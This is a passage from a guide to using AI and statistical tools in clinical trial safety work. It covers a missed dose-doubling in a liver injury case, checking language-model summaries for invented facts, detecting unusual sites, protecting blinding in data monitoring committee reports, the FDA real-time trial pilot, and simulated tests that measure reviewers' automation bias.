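| Safety officer enters the report | Accepts the form with causality blank | "Investigator's assessment missing. Ask the site today." |
| Monitor opens the case | Reads the suggestion first | The narrative and a dated list of doses, with the suggestion still hidden |
| Monitor checks the suggestion | Confirms the antibiotic and assumes a constant dose | "The tool received the narrative. It did not receive the dosing record or laboratory results." |
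| Monitor judges expectedness | Sees "raised liver enzymes" in the brochure and calls the injury expected | The brochure's exact wording beside the hospital's diagnosis |
| Monitor closes the case | Marks it unrelated, and nobody looks again | "Serious and called unrelated. A second reader must confirm." |

The dated list of doses is the safeguard most likely to catch the error. Without using machine learning, the software takes every dose change in the three months before the event from the dosing record and prints "Dose doubled 12 days before onset" above the narrative. If the monitor then records her own view before she sees the suggestion, she would probably choose "possible". The antibiotic may still be the cause, but she does not have to rule it out to find a reasonable possibility that the trial drug caused the injury. The US rules also give liver injury as an example of an event so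 strongly associated with drugs that a single case can be evidence of a causal link.

The next chance to catch the dosing error is when a safety officer phones the site about the blank causality question and speaks to the people who handed out the extra capsules. The second reader is the last chance, but can help only if they also see the dosing record.

If the monitor catches the error on Monday, the sponsor has until 2 May to report in the EU, counting from the day it received the report. A careful team would keep to that date, even though one could argue that the EU reporting period had not started because a SUSAR report must include a causality assessment. If the man develops life-threatening liver failure, the sponsor has seven days from learning of it to report.

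In the United States, a sponsor that first judged the event not reportable and later changes its mind has 15 days from the new decision to report it. It could therefore find the dose change in June and still report on time. By then, though, more participants would have reached week 12 and doubled their dose, and their risk from the error would grow every day, whether or not the sponsor met its deadline.

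The engineer should record this as a missing input. Retraining the model on thousands more narratives would not fix the problem, because this narrative did not include the dose change. The tool should either receive the dosing record or give no causality suggestion when the dosing history is absent.

### Checking a generated summary

A language model that drafts a summary of the same case can make the problem worse. The nurse wrote that the man had taken the study treatment since January. A summary might turn this into "He was on a stable dose of study treatment from January," although the nurse wrote nothing about the dose being stable. Because the claim sounds like something the model found in the narrative, a monitor who reads it has no reason to check the dosing record.

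A monitor can catch an invented fact like this one by checking each statement in the summary against its source. If the statements link to their sources, checking twelve of them might take three minutes. This check does not reveal omissions, like the paracetamol in the earlier example. To find those, the monitor has to read the whole report, which takes ten minutes and uses up the time the summary was supposed to save.

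For this reason, a monitor should not judge causality from a summary alone. It is safer to use the tool to draft the narrative for regulators after she has read the source and made her decision, because she is then more likely to notice what is missing. When the investigator and the sponsor disagree, CCMO requires the narrative to give both opinions. A generated draft could easily leave out the investigator's, which would break this rule and mislead the reader.

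Numbers in a draft need a separate check because a wrong one can look plausible. Ha and colleagues describe a case report in which ChatGPT greatly overestimated two severity scores for a patient with a life-threatening skin reaction. Software can compare dates, doses and laboratory values in a draft with the trial database and mark any that differ. Where the database holds the value, inserting it directly and having the model write only the surrounding text would be better still.

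A link helps only if it leads to the right sentence. The score of 0.36 for finding sentences that describe an adverse event suggests that this can be hard, although newer models probably do better. A link can also lead to a real sentence that doesn't support the claim, as "since January" does not support "stable dose". The reader therefore has to compare the two texts, which is another reason to display them side by side.

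Omissions are easier to see if the summary has fixed headings that the model cannot drop. If the model finds nothing for a heading, it must enter "Not found" rather than leave the line empty. The draft below is for the liver case, with the dosing record and laboratory database connected.

| Item | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Study treatment | From 8 January; dose doubled on 2 April | Dosing record |
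| Event | Jaundice and liver injury, admitted 14 April | Narrative, third sentence |
| Other medicines | Antibiotic course in March | Narrative, second sentence |
| Liver tests before treatment | Normal | Laboratory database |
| Change after stopping treatment | Not found | Narrative and dosing record searched |
| Other possible causes | Antibiotic; no hepatitis tests found | Narrative and laboratory database |
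| Investigator's causality assessment | Missing; site asked on 20 April | Report form |

The headings cover only what the team thought of in advance. If the man had also taken a herbal remedy that the hospital mentioned in passing, the model might leave it out of "Other medicines", and the entry would still look complete. "Not found" can also be wrong if the fact is in a scanned letter that the software could not process. So the safety officer should open the source for every "not found" on a serious event before asking the site.

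## Monitoring trial-wide data with statisticians and a data monitoring committee

Even by reading every report carefully, a safety officer cannot tell that one hospital's thermometer reads low or that liver injuries are more common on the drug than on placebo. The sponsor's statistician looks for patterns across patients with the treatment groups combined, while the data monitoring committee looks at each group separately. Software can help with either job, but the same alert can mean different things to the statistician and the committee, and some alerts should go only to the committee.

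### How software compares sites

Central statistical monitoring assumes that sites following one protocol will produce similar data, apart from chance and ordinary differences between their patients. *Does Central Statistical Monitoring Improve Data Quality?* (de Viron, Trotta and colleagues, 2024) describes a site where patients had a mean temperature of 35.5°C, compared with the trial's average of 36.9°C. After the team had worked with the site for six months, the site's mean was 36.3°C.

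The software has to decide how large a gap is unusual. Sound sites also differ from one another a little, so a good test allows for variation between sites as well as between patients:

z = (site mean − trial mean) ÷ √(variance between sites + variance between patients ÷ number of patients at the site)

Suppose a site with 16 patients has a mean of 36.6°C. The standard deviation is 0.4°C for patients' temperatures and 0.2°C for site means. The formula gives a z of about −1.3. A site with no problem would be at least this far from the average about 18% of the time, so the software raises no alert. A test that ignored the variation between sites would give a z of −3, which looks like strong evidence of a problem.

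Statisticians can compare more than means. *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management* (Fronc, Jakubczyk and colleagues, 2025), a review of 24 papers, describes checks for unusually small variation, which can be a sign of invented data, and for final digits that occur too often, as when staff round every blood pressure to the nearest ten. Other methods look at several variables together. For example, a weight of 50 kg and a height of 190 cm are each unremarkable, but the combination is rare. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a set of values lies from the average after allowing for how the variables normally vary together. Some newer anomaly models group patients by such distances and pick out those who fit no group. In one study in the review, the best settings marked between 5% and 22.5% of patients for investigation, which could be a lot of work in a large trial.

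For event rates, the size of the site matters most. If 10% of participants across a trial stop treatment early, a site where 3 of 10 have stopped has a rate of 30%, but chance alone would produce at least that many about 7% of the time. A site where 20 of 100 have stopped has a lower rate but is much more suspicious, since chance alone would produce at least that many only about once in 500 times. A funnel plot shows each site's rate against its number of patients, with limits that narrow as sites get larger, so a reader can see which sites have unusual rates for their size without doing the calculation.

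### Twenty false alerts from 2,000 tests

Suppose a trial has 100 sites and the software runs 20 tests on each, with a 1% chance of a false alert per test. Across the 2,000 tests, the team should expect 20 false alerts even if nothing is wrong. If the tests are independent, these alerts will fall on about 18 different sites. Now suppose five sites each have a real problem that one test could detect, and the software finds four of them. The team has about 24 alerts, of which 4 point to real problems. Real systems run many more tests. The software that de Viron and colleagues studied typically calculates at least 500 results per site, so at the same 1% rate the team should expect at least 500 false alerts across 100 sites.

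The statistician can make the threshold stricter. Each test produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least this unusual if the site were no different from the others. To keep the chance of even one false alert in the whole trial at 5%, the statistician divides 5% by the number of tests, 2,000, and flags only p-values below 0.000025. This nearly eliminates false alerts but misses moderate problems.

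A less severe method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alerts that are false. The statistician sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit, which is its rank divided by 2,000 and multiplied by the share of false alerts the team will accept. Every result up to the last one that falls within its limit gets an alert. If the team accepts 10%, the limits for the five smallest p-values are 0.00005, 0.0001, 0.00015, 0.0002 and 0.00025. If those p-values are 0.00001, 0.00004, 0.00009, 0.00018 and 0.0006, the first four are within their limits, and the stricter rule would have flagged only one.

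Ranking combines all of a site's results into a single number. Fronc and colleagues give a simplified formula for one such number, the data inconsistency score, as a weighted geometric mean of the site's p-values:

Score = exp(sum of weight × log p-value ÷ sum of weights)

With equal weights, a site whose four p-values are 0.01, 0.02, 0.3 and 0.6 scores 0.08. A site with 0.001, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 scores 0.12 and ranks as less unusual, although it has the most extreme single result. A team using only the ranking might reach that site too late, so it should also look at extreme individual results. Some site will always rank first, even when every site is sound. The team should therefore use the ranking to decide which site to look at first, and not to judge whether that site has a problem.

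Testing new data is often the easiest way to tell chance from a real problem. If the statistician repeats the tests using only data that arrived after the first look, on average about 0.2 of the 20 false alerts will recur, compared with about three of the four alerts caused by real problems. Rerunning the tests on all the data so far works less well, because those data still contain the chance pattern that caused the first alert.

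| Rule | What happens if every site is sound | Sensible action |
|---|---|---|
| Alert at 1% per test | About 20 alerts | Read the data behind each alert; visit nobody yet |
| Threshold divided by 2,000 | A 5% chance of any alert | Contact the site the same day |
| False discovery rate of 10% | A 10% chance of any alert | Query each site, expecting about one alert in ten to be false |
| Ranking | Some site still ranks first | Decide the order of review |
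| Repeat on new data | About 0.2 repeated alerts | Query or visit sites that alert twice |

Nobody should wait for new data if the alert suggests that participants are in danger, for example if a site seems to be giving double doses. A telephone call takes little effort, even if the alert turns out to be false.

### How well site comparisons find real problems

*Detection of atypical data in multicenter clinical trials using unsupervised statistical monitoring* (Trotta, Kabeya and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known test with planted anomalies. Researchers took data from a large Japanese trial in gastric cancer and altered the records in computer simulations, varying how many centres, patients and variables they changed. A second team, which did not know where the changes were, then ran the monitoring software. Specificity was above 93% in every scenario. In a trial with 99 sound sites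 and one bad one, a specificity of 93% would mean about seven false flags.

Sensitivity rose with the share of patients and the number of variables that the researchers had altered, so no single figure would describe it, and the abstract gives none. The lead author's later summary, *Harnessing CSM to Drive Risk-Based Quality Management* (Trotta, 2020), reports that no method could detect changes to a single categorical variable, however many patients or centres they affected. The software did find changes to one continuous variable, such as a laboratory value, if they affected most patients at a single centre. A site whose only mistake was to record the wrong category for its adverse events could therefore escape notice. Trotta works for CluePoints, which sells the software.

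*Performance of four centralized statistical monitoring methods for early detection* (Niangoran, Journot and colleagues, 2023) gives sensitivity figures from a different simulation, in which each trial had ten centres of 50 participants and one centre had a shifted mean. The mixed-effects model in the table is the type of test shown in the formula above.

| Method | Sensitivity, mean shifted by 20% | Sensitivity, mean shifted by 40% | Specificity |
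|---|---|---|---|
| Student's t-test | 90% | 100% | Never above 45% |
| Bayesian mixture model | 73% | 97% | Never above 45% |
| Distance method | 52% | 97% | Above 90% |
| Mixed-effects model | 26% | 81% | Above 90% |

The t-test probably had such poor specificity because it ignores ordinary variation between sites. With a specificity of 45%, it would flag about five of the nine sound centres. The two methods with high specificity raise few false alerts but miss many moderate shifts, and Niangoran and colleagues point out that errors large enough for these methods to catch reliably are implausible for measurements such as weight. They recommend using the methods in addition to other monitoring, which seems right as long as nobody treats a site without an alert as if it had passed an inspection.

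Simulations cannot show whether flagged sites have problems that matter. *Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring* (Cragg, Hurley and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 30 reports on such methods. Of these, 21 assessed effectiveness in some way, but most of the 21 gave little information about whether the concerns the methods raised were meaningful. *Improving efficiency of on-site monitoring in multicentre clinical trials by targeting visits* (Knott, Valdes-Marquez and colleagues, 2015) is a small exception. A senior monitor visited 12 sites with high statistical scores and 9 comparison sites, including some that local teams thought might have problems. The visits found something wrong at 11 of the 12 high-scoring sites and 2 of the 9 comparison sites, though most of the findings were minor signs of sloppy practice.

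De Viron and colleagues followed 1,111 flagged sites in 159 trials and found that 83% had a less unusual score by the time the team closed its investigation. Some of these sites would have improved by chance, because a site flagged when its data look most extreme will usually look more ordinary later. In two older trials without central monitoring, 56% of such sites improved (95% confidence interval 41% to 70%). The difference suggests that central monitoring has a real benefit, but the comparison rests on only two trials, and several of the researchers work for the vendor.

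A site can have unusual data without having done anything wrong. *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring* describes a trial in which one centre stood out because its patients were older and had longer medical histories, and they went on to report more severe bleeding. A data manager looking for errors might have closed that alert as harmless, but a medical monitor would want to know whether those patients needed closer care.

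### How the committee works

The committee's charter sets out its procedures, and the committee and sponsor should agree on it before the first patient enrols. CTTI considers it essential that the committee include clinicians who know the disease and statisticians who know trial monitoring. It suggests adding other experts, such as toxicologists, where a trial needs them.

Committee meetings have an open session and a closed one. In the open session, the sponsor's trial leaders can discuss recruitment and data quality with the committee. They leave before the closed session, when the committee sees benefits and harms by treatment group. An independent centre prepares the closed report, and its lead statistician attends every meeting. CTTI wants this centre to receive data on a regular schedule rather than just before meetings, so that it can respond to urgent requests from the committee.

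The committee may request extra analyses or call an unscheduled meeting without telling the sponsor, because a sponsor who learned that the committee had asked for all liver results by treatment group could guess what it had seen. For the same reason, the committee's recommendations should contain as little information as possible and go to people at the sponsor who do not run the trial. CTTI also advises that the committee not take any part in redesigning the trial after it has seen results by group.

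### How an alert can reveal the treatment

A model can reveal who is taking the drug even if nobody gives it the treatment codes. Suppose the arthritis drug sharply lowers C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation in the blood. The sponsor has hidden the C-reactive protein results from the trial team, but they are among the inputs to a model that flags unusual laboratory patterns. The model flags 30 of every 100 participants on the drug and 3 of every 100 on placebo. If the groups are the same size, a flagged participant has a 91% chance of being on the drug (30 ÷ 33), and an unflagged one has a 42% chance (70 ÷ 167). The medical monitor can therefore make a good guess about many participants, which could influence how she judges their adverse events.

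Explanations make this worse, since a screen that names C-reactive protein as the reason for a flag reveals the hidden result. Alerts that compare the groups can also reveal too much. The trial team should not learn that event rates differ between groups, even if the message does not name the worse group. If team members know that the software would send such a message, they can also infer something from its absence. These comparisons should run only on the independent statistician's system, and the restrictions on the report should also apply to the vendor's support staff and the engineers' error logs.

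To check whether a model's output could reveal treatment assignments, the independent statistician can compare how often the model flags participants in each group. A large difference is a reason to withhold the output from the blinded team. It may also be the first evidence of real harm, so the statistician should report it to the committee, not the engineer.

The table gives a reasonable division for a blinded trial.

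| Output | Who receives it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of sites, groups combined | Trial team; committee in open session | The team has to query the site, and the groups stay mixed |
| Dangerous laboratory value in one participant | Investigator and medical monitor, immediately | The participant needs care whatever the treatment |
| Score that uses a result hidden from the team | Independent statistician | The score can reveal what the result would have revealed |
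| Event rate for the whole trial | Trial team and committee | It can reveal a rise without showing which group caused it |
| Event rate or alert by treatment group | Independent statistician; committee in closed session | It shows which treatment looks worse |
| Forecast of the trial's final result | Committee, if its charter provides for this | The team might run the trial differently if it knew |

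If only the independent statistician sees a score suggesting that a participant's liver is failing, the investigator may not know to act. The charter should name a physician outside the trial team who can warn the investigator without disclosing the participant's treatment.

### Why an alert is not a stopping rule

An alert means somebody should look at the data, and a false one wastes perhaps an hour. Stopping a trial needs much stronger evidence, because stopping by mistake can deprive patients of a treatment that works, and the committee has to weigh the harm against any benefit. A stopping rule sets out in advance which comparison the committee will make, when, and how large a difference would justify stopping. The charter also specifies whether the rule binds the committee or only guides it.

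Testing the data repeatedly as they build up makes false alarms more likely. If two treatments are equally safe, a single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference. If the statistician repeats the test at equal intervals, the chance of at least one false finding is about 8% after two tests, 14% after five, 19% after ten and 25% after twenty. This chance grows more slowly than it would with separate sets of data, because each test includes the data from earlier ones. Software that compares liver injuries between treatment groups every month will therefore quite often raise an alarm about a safe drug during a two-year trial.

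Statisticians deal with this by dividing the permitted error among planned looks. With five equally spaced looks, for example, a threshold of about 1.6% at each keeps the overall chance of a false positive near 5%. That calculation does not account for an unplanned look after an alert. The committee should still examine the data when participants may be at risk, but it should treat the p-value as weaker evidence than the same value at a planned look. For a severe harm, the committee may reasonably recommend stopping the trial before any test reaches its threshold.

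### What a member needs beside an alert

Suppose the committee receives the alert "Liver injuries: 8 on drug, 2 on placebo." These counts alone can't show whether the drug quadruples the risk, because the groups differ in size and time on treatment. The trial assigned 200 people to the drug and 100 to placebo, so the shares with liver injuries are 4% and 2%. Many people on placebo also stopped treatment early because their arthritis did not improve. The drug group has been treated for 1,600 person-months in total and the placebo group for 500, which gives 0.5 injuries per 100 person-months on the drug and 0.4 on placebo. The ratio of these rates is 1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.25 to 12, so the data are compatible with both no effect and a very serious one.

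Dividing by time on treatment can also mislead. If the drug injures the liver mostly in the first two months, the later, safer months lower the overall rate. A member should ask when each injury occurred, or compare the groups over the first two months alone.

The data are also never quite up to date. Suppose three more liver injuries occurred before the data cut-off, and sites have reported them but staff have not yet entered them in the database. If all three patients were on the drug, counting them raises the ratio from 1.25 to 1.7. An alert without a cut-off date hides this possibility.

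| Beside the alert | Entry in this example | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment group | 8 on drug, 2 on placebo | Reading a total of 10 as evidence about the drug |
| Denominators | 200 and 100 participants | Comparing raw counts from unequal groups |
| Exposure | 1,600 and 500 person-months, with the date of each injury | Overlooking that one group took treatment for longer |
| Interval | Ratio 1.25, from about 0.25 to 12 | Taking a small difference as proof of safety or of harm |
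| Data delay | Cut-off date; three reports awaiting entry | Treating the count as complete |
| Looks so far | Sixth monthly test, none of them in the analysis plan | Reading the p-value as if this were the only test |

### AI expertise on the committee

Someone has to explain model outputs to the committee, but that person may not need to be a member. In *Do DSMBs Need AI Expertise?* (2026), Advarra, a company that sells trial review services, argues that these committees, also called data and safety monitoring boards (DSMBs), judge evidence rather than build models. It concludes that they need clear explanations and access to a specialist when a trial calls for one. Advarra expects the committee's statistician to do most of the explaining, but says that trials using machine learning to help define outcomes or adapt the design may need someone who can explain how the models work and how developers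 validated them.

The main argument for a permanent member is that a committee can only call an expert if it realises something is wrong. A clinician may not think to ask whether a vendor updated the model between two meetings, or whether the training data included patients on this class of drug. A member would also see the closed data at every meeting, whereas an outside expert might arrive late and not know the trial. The most available expert is often the vendor's engineer, who has a conflict of interest.

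Access to an expert seems sufficient when a model only draws attention to data that the committee can examine itself. If the alert about liver injuries is wrong, the committee will see that from the counts and exposure. The case for making the expert a member is stronger when the committee cannot check the model's output, for example when the model measures the trial's main outcome from scans or helps to choose each patient's dose. No experiment seems to have compared the two arrangements. A committee that chooses access should name in the charter an expert who is independent of the sponsor and the vendor, and who signs the confidentiality agreement before enrolment starts. The committee can then invite that person to a closed session at short notice, without asking the sponsor for help.

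### FDA's real-time trials and AI pilot

Committees normally meet at intervals and review data from some weeks earlier, and regulators may wait much longer. On 28 April 2026, FDA (2026) announced two trials that will send it agreed safety signals and results as they arise. AstraZeneca's TRAVERSE is a phase 2 trial in mantle cell lymphoma, and Amgen's STREAM-SCLC is a phase 1b trial in small cell lung cancer that was still choosing its final sites. FDA had agreed with each sponsor which signals to report, and had already received and validated some from TRAVERSE. This shows that a sponsor can send FDA these data, but it is not yet evidence that earlier data protect participants better.

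The data pass through a platform from Paradigm Health, which calls itself the initiative's sole technology provider in a press release (Paradigm Health, 2026). A fault in its software could therefore affect both trials.

FDA also proposed a wider pilot on the use of AI in early trials. According to TechTarget's *FDA moves toward real-time review of clinical trial data*, sponsors could use AI to monitor safety, flag signals, choose doses and recruit patients. Analysts quoted in Fierce Biotech's *FDA unveils plan for real-time review of clinical trial data* saw the pilot as a logical next step rather than a major change. FDA planned to publish its selection criteria in July and choose participants in August, but it extended the comment period by a month, to 29 June, and it is unclear whether it kept to the timetable. The initiative's most visible champions, the commissioner and the chief AI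 officer, have since left FDA, and nobody had taken their place by early June, according to Schell's *3 Views From Inside FDA's RTCT Pilot*. FDA's separate pilot for getting drugs into human testing sooner did go ahead in September, according to Wu's (2026) *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*.

Companies and academics who commented on the AI pilot asked FDA to clarify the pilot's aims and set up a governance structure with specific measures of success, according to RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*. Schell reports that critics worry that people will feel pressure to react to immature signals and that the boundary between sponsor and regulator will blur. One critic, the inspection consultant Sarah Moeller, objects that sending data quickly does not ensure that anyone has checked them or that the data monitoring committee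 has reviewed them. Emma Meagher of the University of Pennsylvania, a participant in the project, told Schell that it was too early to say whether the system would save work.

The worry about immature signals is well founded, because reviewers can look at a continuous stream of data any number of times. Early trials often have no comparison group, so there may be no blinding to protect. But FDA's stated goal is to run real-time trials in all phases of drug development. In a large blinded trial, its reviewers could see a difference between groups before the committee did. If they then questioned the sponsor about liver safety, the sponsor could infer from the question alone what the closed data showed. Before enrolment in such a trial, the sponsor, FDA and the committee would need to agree who receives results by treatment group, whether everyone works from the same data cut-off, and who may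 contact the sponsor about a signal.

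## Testing the tool with the team before the trial starts

Before the first participant enrols, someone has to watch the staff, or people like them, work with the tool to see what they do when an alert arrives. Rules about who receives an alert do not show this. The test is needed even if the team already has the vendor's accuracy figures and favourable comments from colleagues who have tried the screen, because neither measures the decisions people make with the tool.

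### Accuracy, satisfaction and decisions

An accuracy test compares the tool's outputs with known answers and needs no users. A satisfaction survey collects users' opinions of the tool. A decision test checks whether users reach the right conclusions with the tool and without it, so it is the only one of the three that can measure automation bias.

TrialGPT 2.0, software that uses a language model to suggest clinical trials a patient could join, has been tested alone, rated by users, and tested in use. It doesn't monitor safety, but its users also read a patient's record and judge it against written criteria. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool alone agreed with reference answers on 89.0% of 900 pairings of a patient with a trial. Thirteen clinical reviewers rated eight statements about it from 1 to 5, and 85 of the 104 ratings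 were favourable (4 or 5). Two clinicians then sorted the 900 pairings, each using the tool for half of them. Despite its earlier results, the tool did not make the clinicians more accurate. They agreed with the reference answers on 94.0% of pairings with it and 94.2% without it.

The tool did change the kind of mistake clinicians made. Severe errors, in which a clinician confused the best category with the worst, fell from 16 without the tool to 5 with it. Clinicians wrongly recommended 1 unsuitable trial, down from 14, but wrongly dismissed 4 suitable ones, up from 2. These numbers are too small to mean much, but a wrongly dismissed trial is the counterpart of a missed case in safety monitoring, so a safety team should count the two kinds of error separately.

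The agreement figures are also somewhat inflated, because the reference answers came partly from the same two clinicians. They and a third clinician each labelled every pairing, and a fourth settled the disagreements. A safety team should get its reference answers from people who don't take part in the test.

The acceptance ratings in the questionnaire are easy to misunderstand. "Content safety" was rated highest, with a mean of 4.92, but this item only asked reviewers whether they had seen no violent, offensive or otherwise harmful content, not whether a wrong suggestion could harm a patient. Saving time received one of the lowest ratings, 3.85, although the two clinicians had decided in 55% less time with the tool. That measurement left out the time spent reading the patient's record, which may be why the reviewers noticed less of a benefit.

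*Authoring and Management of Transparent Research Integrity Assessments of Randomised Clinical Trial* (Markovic, Indukuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot of INSPECT-AI, a tool that helps researchers check whether published trials are trustworthy. Thirteen volunteers made 104 assessments of 69 publications. Six volunteers (46%, 95% confidence interval about 19% to 75%) found the tool easy or very easy to use, nine found it fairly or very user-friendly, and none found it difficult. These ratings are reasonable evidence of feasibility and usability, which the pilot was meant to assess. They do not show whether the assessments were correct, because a volunteer who accepted every suggestion might also have found the tool very easy to use. The researchers had offered the volunteers some publications with known problems, so they could have tested this by counting how many of those problems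 people found with and without the tool.

Poor ratings are more useful to a safety team than good ones. If five of 13 safety officers find a screen confusing, the team should fix it before paying for a larger test. Good ratings suggest that staff will be willing to use the tool, but FDA notes that a person can make several errors in a test without noticing and have no complaints afterwards. The agency therefore wants developers to observe people doing critical tasks and to use interviews only as a supplement.

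### Setting up a simulated safety review

The hypothetical test below is for the expedited-reporting flag described earlier. Sixteen safety officers read reports and decide whether to send each one to the medical monitor as a possible SUSAR, leave it in the ordinary queue, or ask the site a question first. The team places known wrong outputs, called seeded errors, among the others to measure whether reviewers catch them. A seeded false alert is a flag on a report that doesn't need one, and a seeded miss is a possible SUSAR with no flag.

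| Reports in each set of 24 | Tool's output | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| 6 possible SUSARs | Flag | Send to the monitor |
| 4 possible SUSARs (seeded misses) | No flag | Send to the monitor |
| 4 ordinary reports (seeded false alerts) | Flag | Leave in the queue |
| 7 ordinary reports | No flag | Leave in the queue |
| 3 reports that lack a necessary fact | No flag | Ask the site |

The reports should come from completed trials, with names removed but missing dates and vague letters left as they are. Two physicians who take no part in the test decide on the right response to each report. Reports they disagree on have to be left out, which makes the set somewhat easier than real work. Festor and colleagues took a similar precaution in their intensive care simulation by trying out the scenarios on specialists who were not in the experiment.

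The best seeded errors are ones the tool has actually made, such as missing the liver injury that a site described only as "abnormal bloods", because invented errors tend to be too obvious. The first few outputs should be correct, as in the intensive care simulation, to establish some trust.

Ten of the 24 reports are possible SUSARs, compared with 2 in 100 in the earlier example. A test with four seeded misses at the realistic rate would require each person to read almost 1,800 unflagged reports, which would take about 300 hours. The high share of cases is therefore necessary, but as with the mammogram readers, it means the test will probably underestimate how many misses get past people in real work.

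Time pressure is easier to reproduce. If the department allows ten minutes per report, participants get four hours for 24 reports, with the usual telephone calls and emails. A colleague plays the trial site and uses a script to answer their questions. FDA recommends including distractions and multitasking where they could affect use. It rules out asking participants to think aloud in the final test, because people don't normally do this while working. Participants should get the same training as real users and wait at least an hour, perhaps several days, before the test, because people forget what they learned.

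Other users need their own sessions because they make different decisions. A medical monitor might judge causality in cases where the tool's suggestion is sometimes wrong. The trial statistician might review a set of site alerts that includes one false alert and omits one faulty site.

The team is measuring its colleagues' mistakes, so it should tell them beforehand that some outputs may be wrong, but not how many or which. It should explain the seeded errors afterwards, as Festor and colleagues did, so that people don't judge the real tool by the deliberately faulty one. Managers should not see individual scores. Otherwise participants will be unusually careful during the test, and the team will learn little about how they normally work.

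### Comparing work with the tool and without it

The team can compare work with and without the tool in two ways. In a parallel design, half of the participants use the tool and half do not. Experience with the tool therefore can't affect anyone's work without it, but reviewers differ in skill, and with eight people in each group, one group may be better by chance. In a crossover design, each participant works both with and without the tool, and the two results are compared for each person. If differences in skill account for half of the variation in participants' scores, a parallel design needs about four times as many participants as a crossover design for the same precision.

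In a crossover, the first session changes how people work in the second. They may know the report form better, be tired, or remember a case. Suppose practice alone raises the share of cases reviewers catch by five percentage points. If everyone works without the tool first, the tool will appear five points better than it is. Starting half the participants with the tool and half without it corrects for this, because practice then helps both conditions equally.

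If each person sees each report only once, they can't rely on memory of an earlier reading. Fang and colleagues split 100 patients in half, and each clinician used the tool for a different half. The safety team can do the same with two sets of 24 reports, so that eight people read each set with the tool and the other eight read it without. It should also balance which set comes first.

Balancing the order does not remove a carry-over effect that runs in only one direction. People who have used the tool may keep looking only in the places they learned to check with it, as some participants seemed to do after Vicente and Matute switched off their simulated AI, while people who start without the tool have no such habit. A gap of a week or two between sessions may help. The statistician should also compare the first sessions alone, which amount to a small parallel trial. If the result differs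 greatly from that of the whole crossover, the carry-over may be serious, although with eight people on each side the difference could also be due to chance.

For most trial teams a crossover is the better choice, because experienced reviewers are scarce.

### Measuring reliance

All the numbers in this table are invented. In each row without the tool, participants had the same reports as in the matching row with the tool, but saw no flags.

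| Measure | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Omission rate: seeded misses not sent to the monitor | 32 of 64 (50%) | 20 of 64 (31%) |
| Commission rate: seeded false alerts sent to the monitor | 14 of 64 (22%) | 8 of 64 (13%) |
| Rejection of correct outputs: correctly flagged cases not sent | 4 of 96 (4%) | 20 of 96 (21%) |
| Correct escalation: site asked for the necessary fact | 29 of 48 (60%) | 36 of 48 (75%) |
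| Median time per report | 7 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Comprehension: could explain what a flag means | 14 of 16 | Not applicable |
| Comprehension: could explain what a missing flag means | 9 of 16 | Not applicable |

Overall, participants missed 36 of 160 possible SUSARs with the tool (23%) and 40 without it (25%). This small difference depends on how many cases the team chose to include that the tool had missed. The tool flagged only six cases in ten in this test, while its sensitivity on old reports was 90%. At 90% sensitivity, the earlier formula for missed cases gives a miss rate of about 9% with the tool and 22% without it. At 68%, the lowest sensitivity consistent with the earlier test results, the rates would be about 19% and 24%.

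The tool therefore reduces missed cases overall, but a participant whose reaction it fails to flag is worse off than without the tool. The answers to the comprehension questions may explain this, because seven of the 16 safety officers thought a missing flag meant the tool had cleared the report. Suppose those seven let through 22 of their 28 seeded misses (79%), while the other nine let through 10 of 36 (28%), about the same rate as people working without the tool. The team should then change the wording for unflagged reports before changing the model. An explanation found after seeing the results can be wrong, so the team has to run a new test to confirm that the wording was the cause.

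Comprehension questions should be open and neutral. Nearly everyone will answer yes to "Do you understand that unflagged reports still need reading?", so asking "What would you do with a report that has no flag?" reveals more.

The fall in correct escalation matters because the tool flagged none of the three incomplete reports. A safety officer who takes the lack of a flag as reassurance does not ask the site for the missing dosing dates. A tool can also improve escalation. In the intensive care simulation, physicians asked for a second opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any recommendation and in 57% after they saw a dangerous one. The team should also count unnecessary questions to sites, since a reviewer who queried every report would score perfectly on correct escalation.

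Time is the measure most likely to impress managers and the easiest to misread. The safety officers saved two minutes per report with the tool, but they may have done so by skimming the unflagged reports. FDA treats speed as a measure of success only where it is clinically relevant, as with a defibrillator. Saving two minutes on a report is rarely clinically relevant, though meeting a seven-day reporting deadline can be.

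### What 60 correct judgements can show

Suppose that in another test reviewers made 60 judgements about seeded errors and got every one right. It would be a mistake to conclude that they never fail. If the true failure rate is p and the judgements are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

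(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%

Reviewers who fail once in 20 times could still get a perfect score on 60 judgements. If a test finds no failures, dividing 3 by the number of judgements gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate, which is 5% for 60. To bring the limit down to 1%, the team would need about 300 judgements without a failure.

The 60 judgements are probably not independent. If ten people made six each, one careful person contributed six successes that partly reflect the same habit. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of judgements:

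Effective number = total judgements ÷ (1 + (judgements per person − 1) × correlation)

The correlation is 0 if a person's result on one report doesn't help predict their result on the next, and 1 if each person always succeeds or always fails. With a correlation of 0.2, the 60 judgements give as much information as 30 independent ones, and the true failure rate could be as high as about 10%. With a correlation of 1, they give only as much as 10, and the rate could be as high as 26%. A team that wants a more precise estimate therefore gains more from recruiting new people than from giving the same people more reports.

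Recruiting more reviewers does not widen the range of errors tested. If all ten reviewers saw the same six seeded errors, the test shows only how people handle those six. The tool may make a different kind of error that nobody thought to include.

The invented results are also uncertain. The omission rate of 50% comes from 16 people making four judgements each. Assuming the same correlation of 0.2, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 65%. The increase of 19 percentage points over work without the tool would have an interval of roughly 2 to 35 points even if every judgement were independent.

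### Small tests, the final test and first live use

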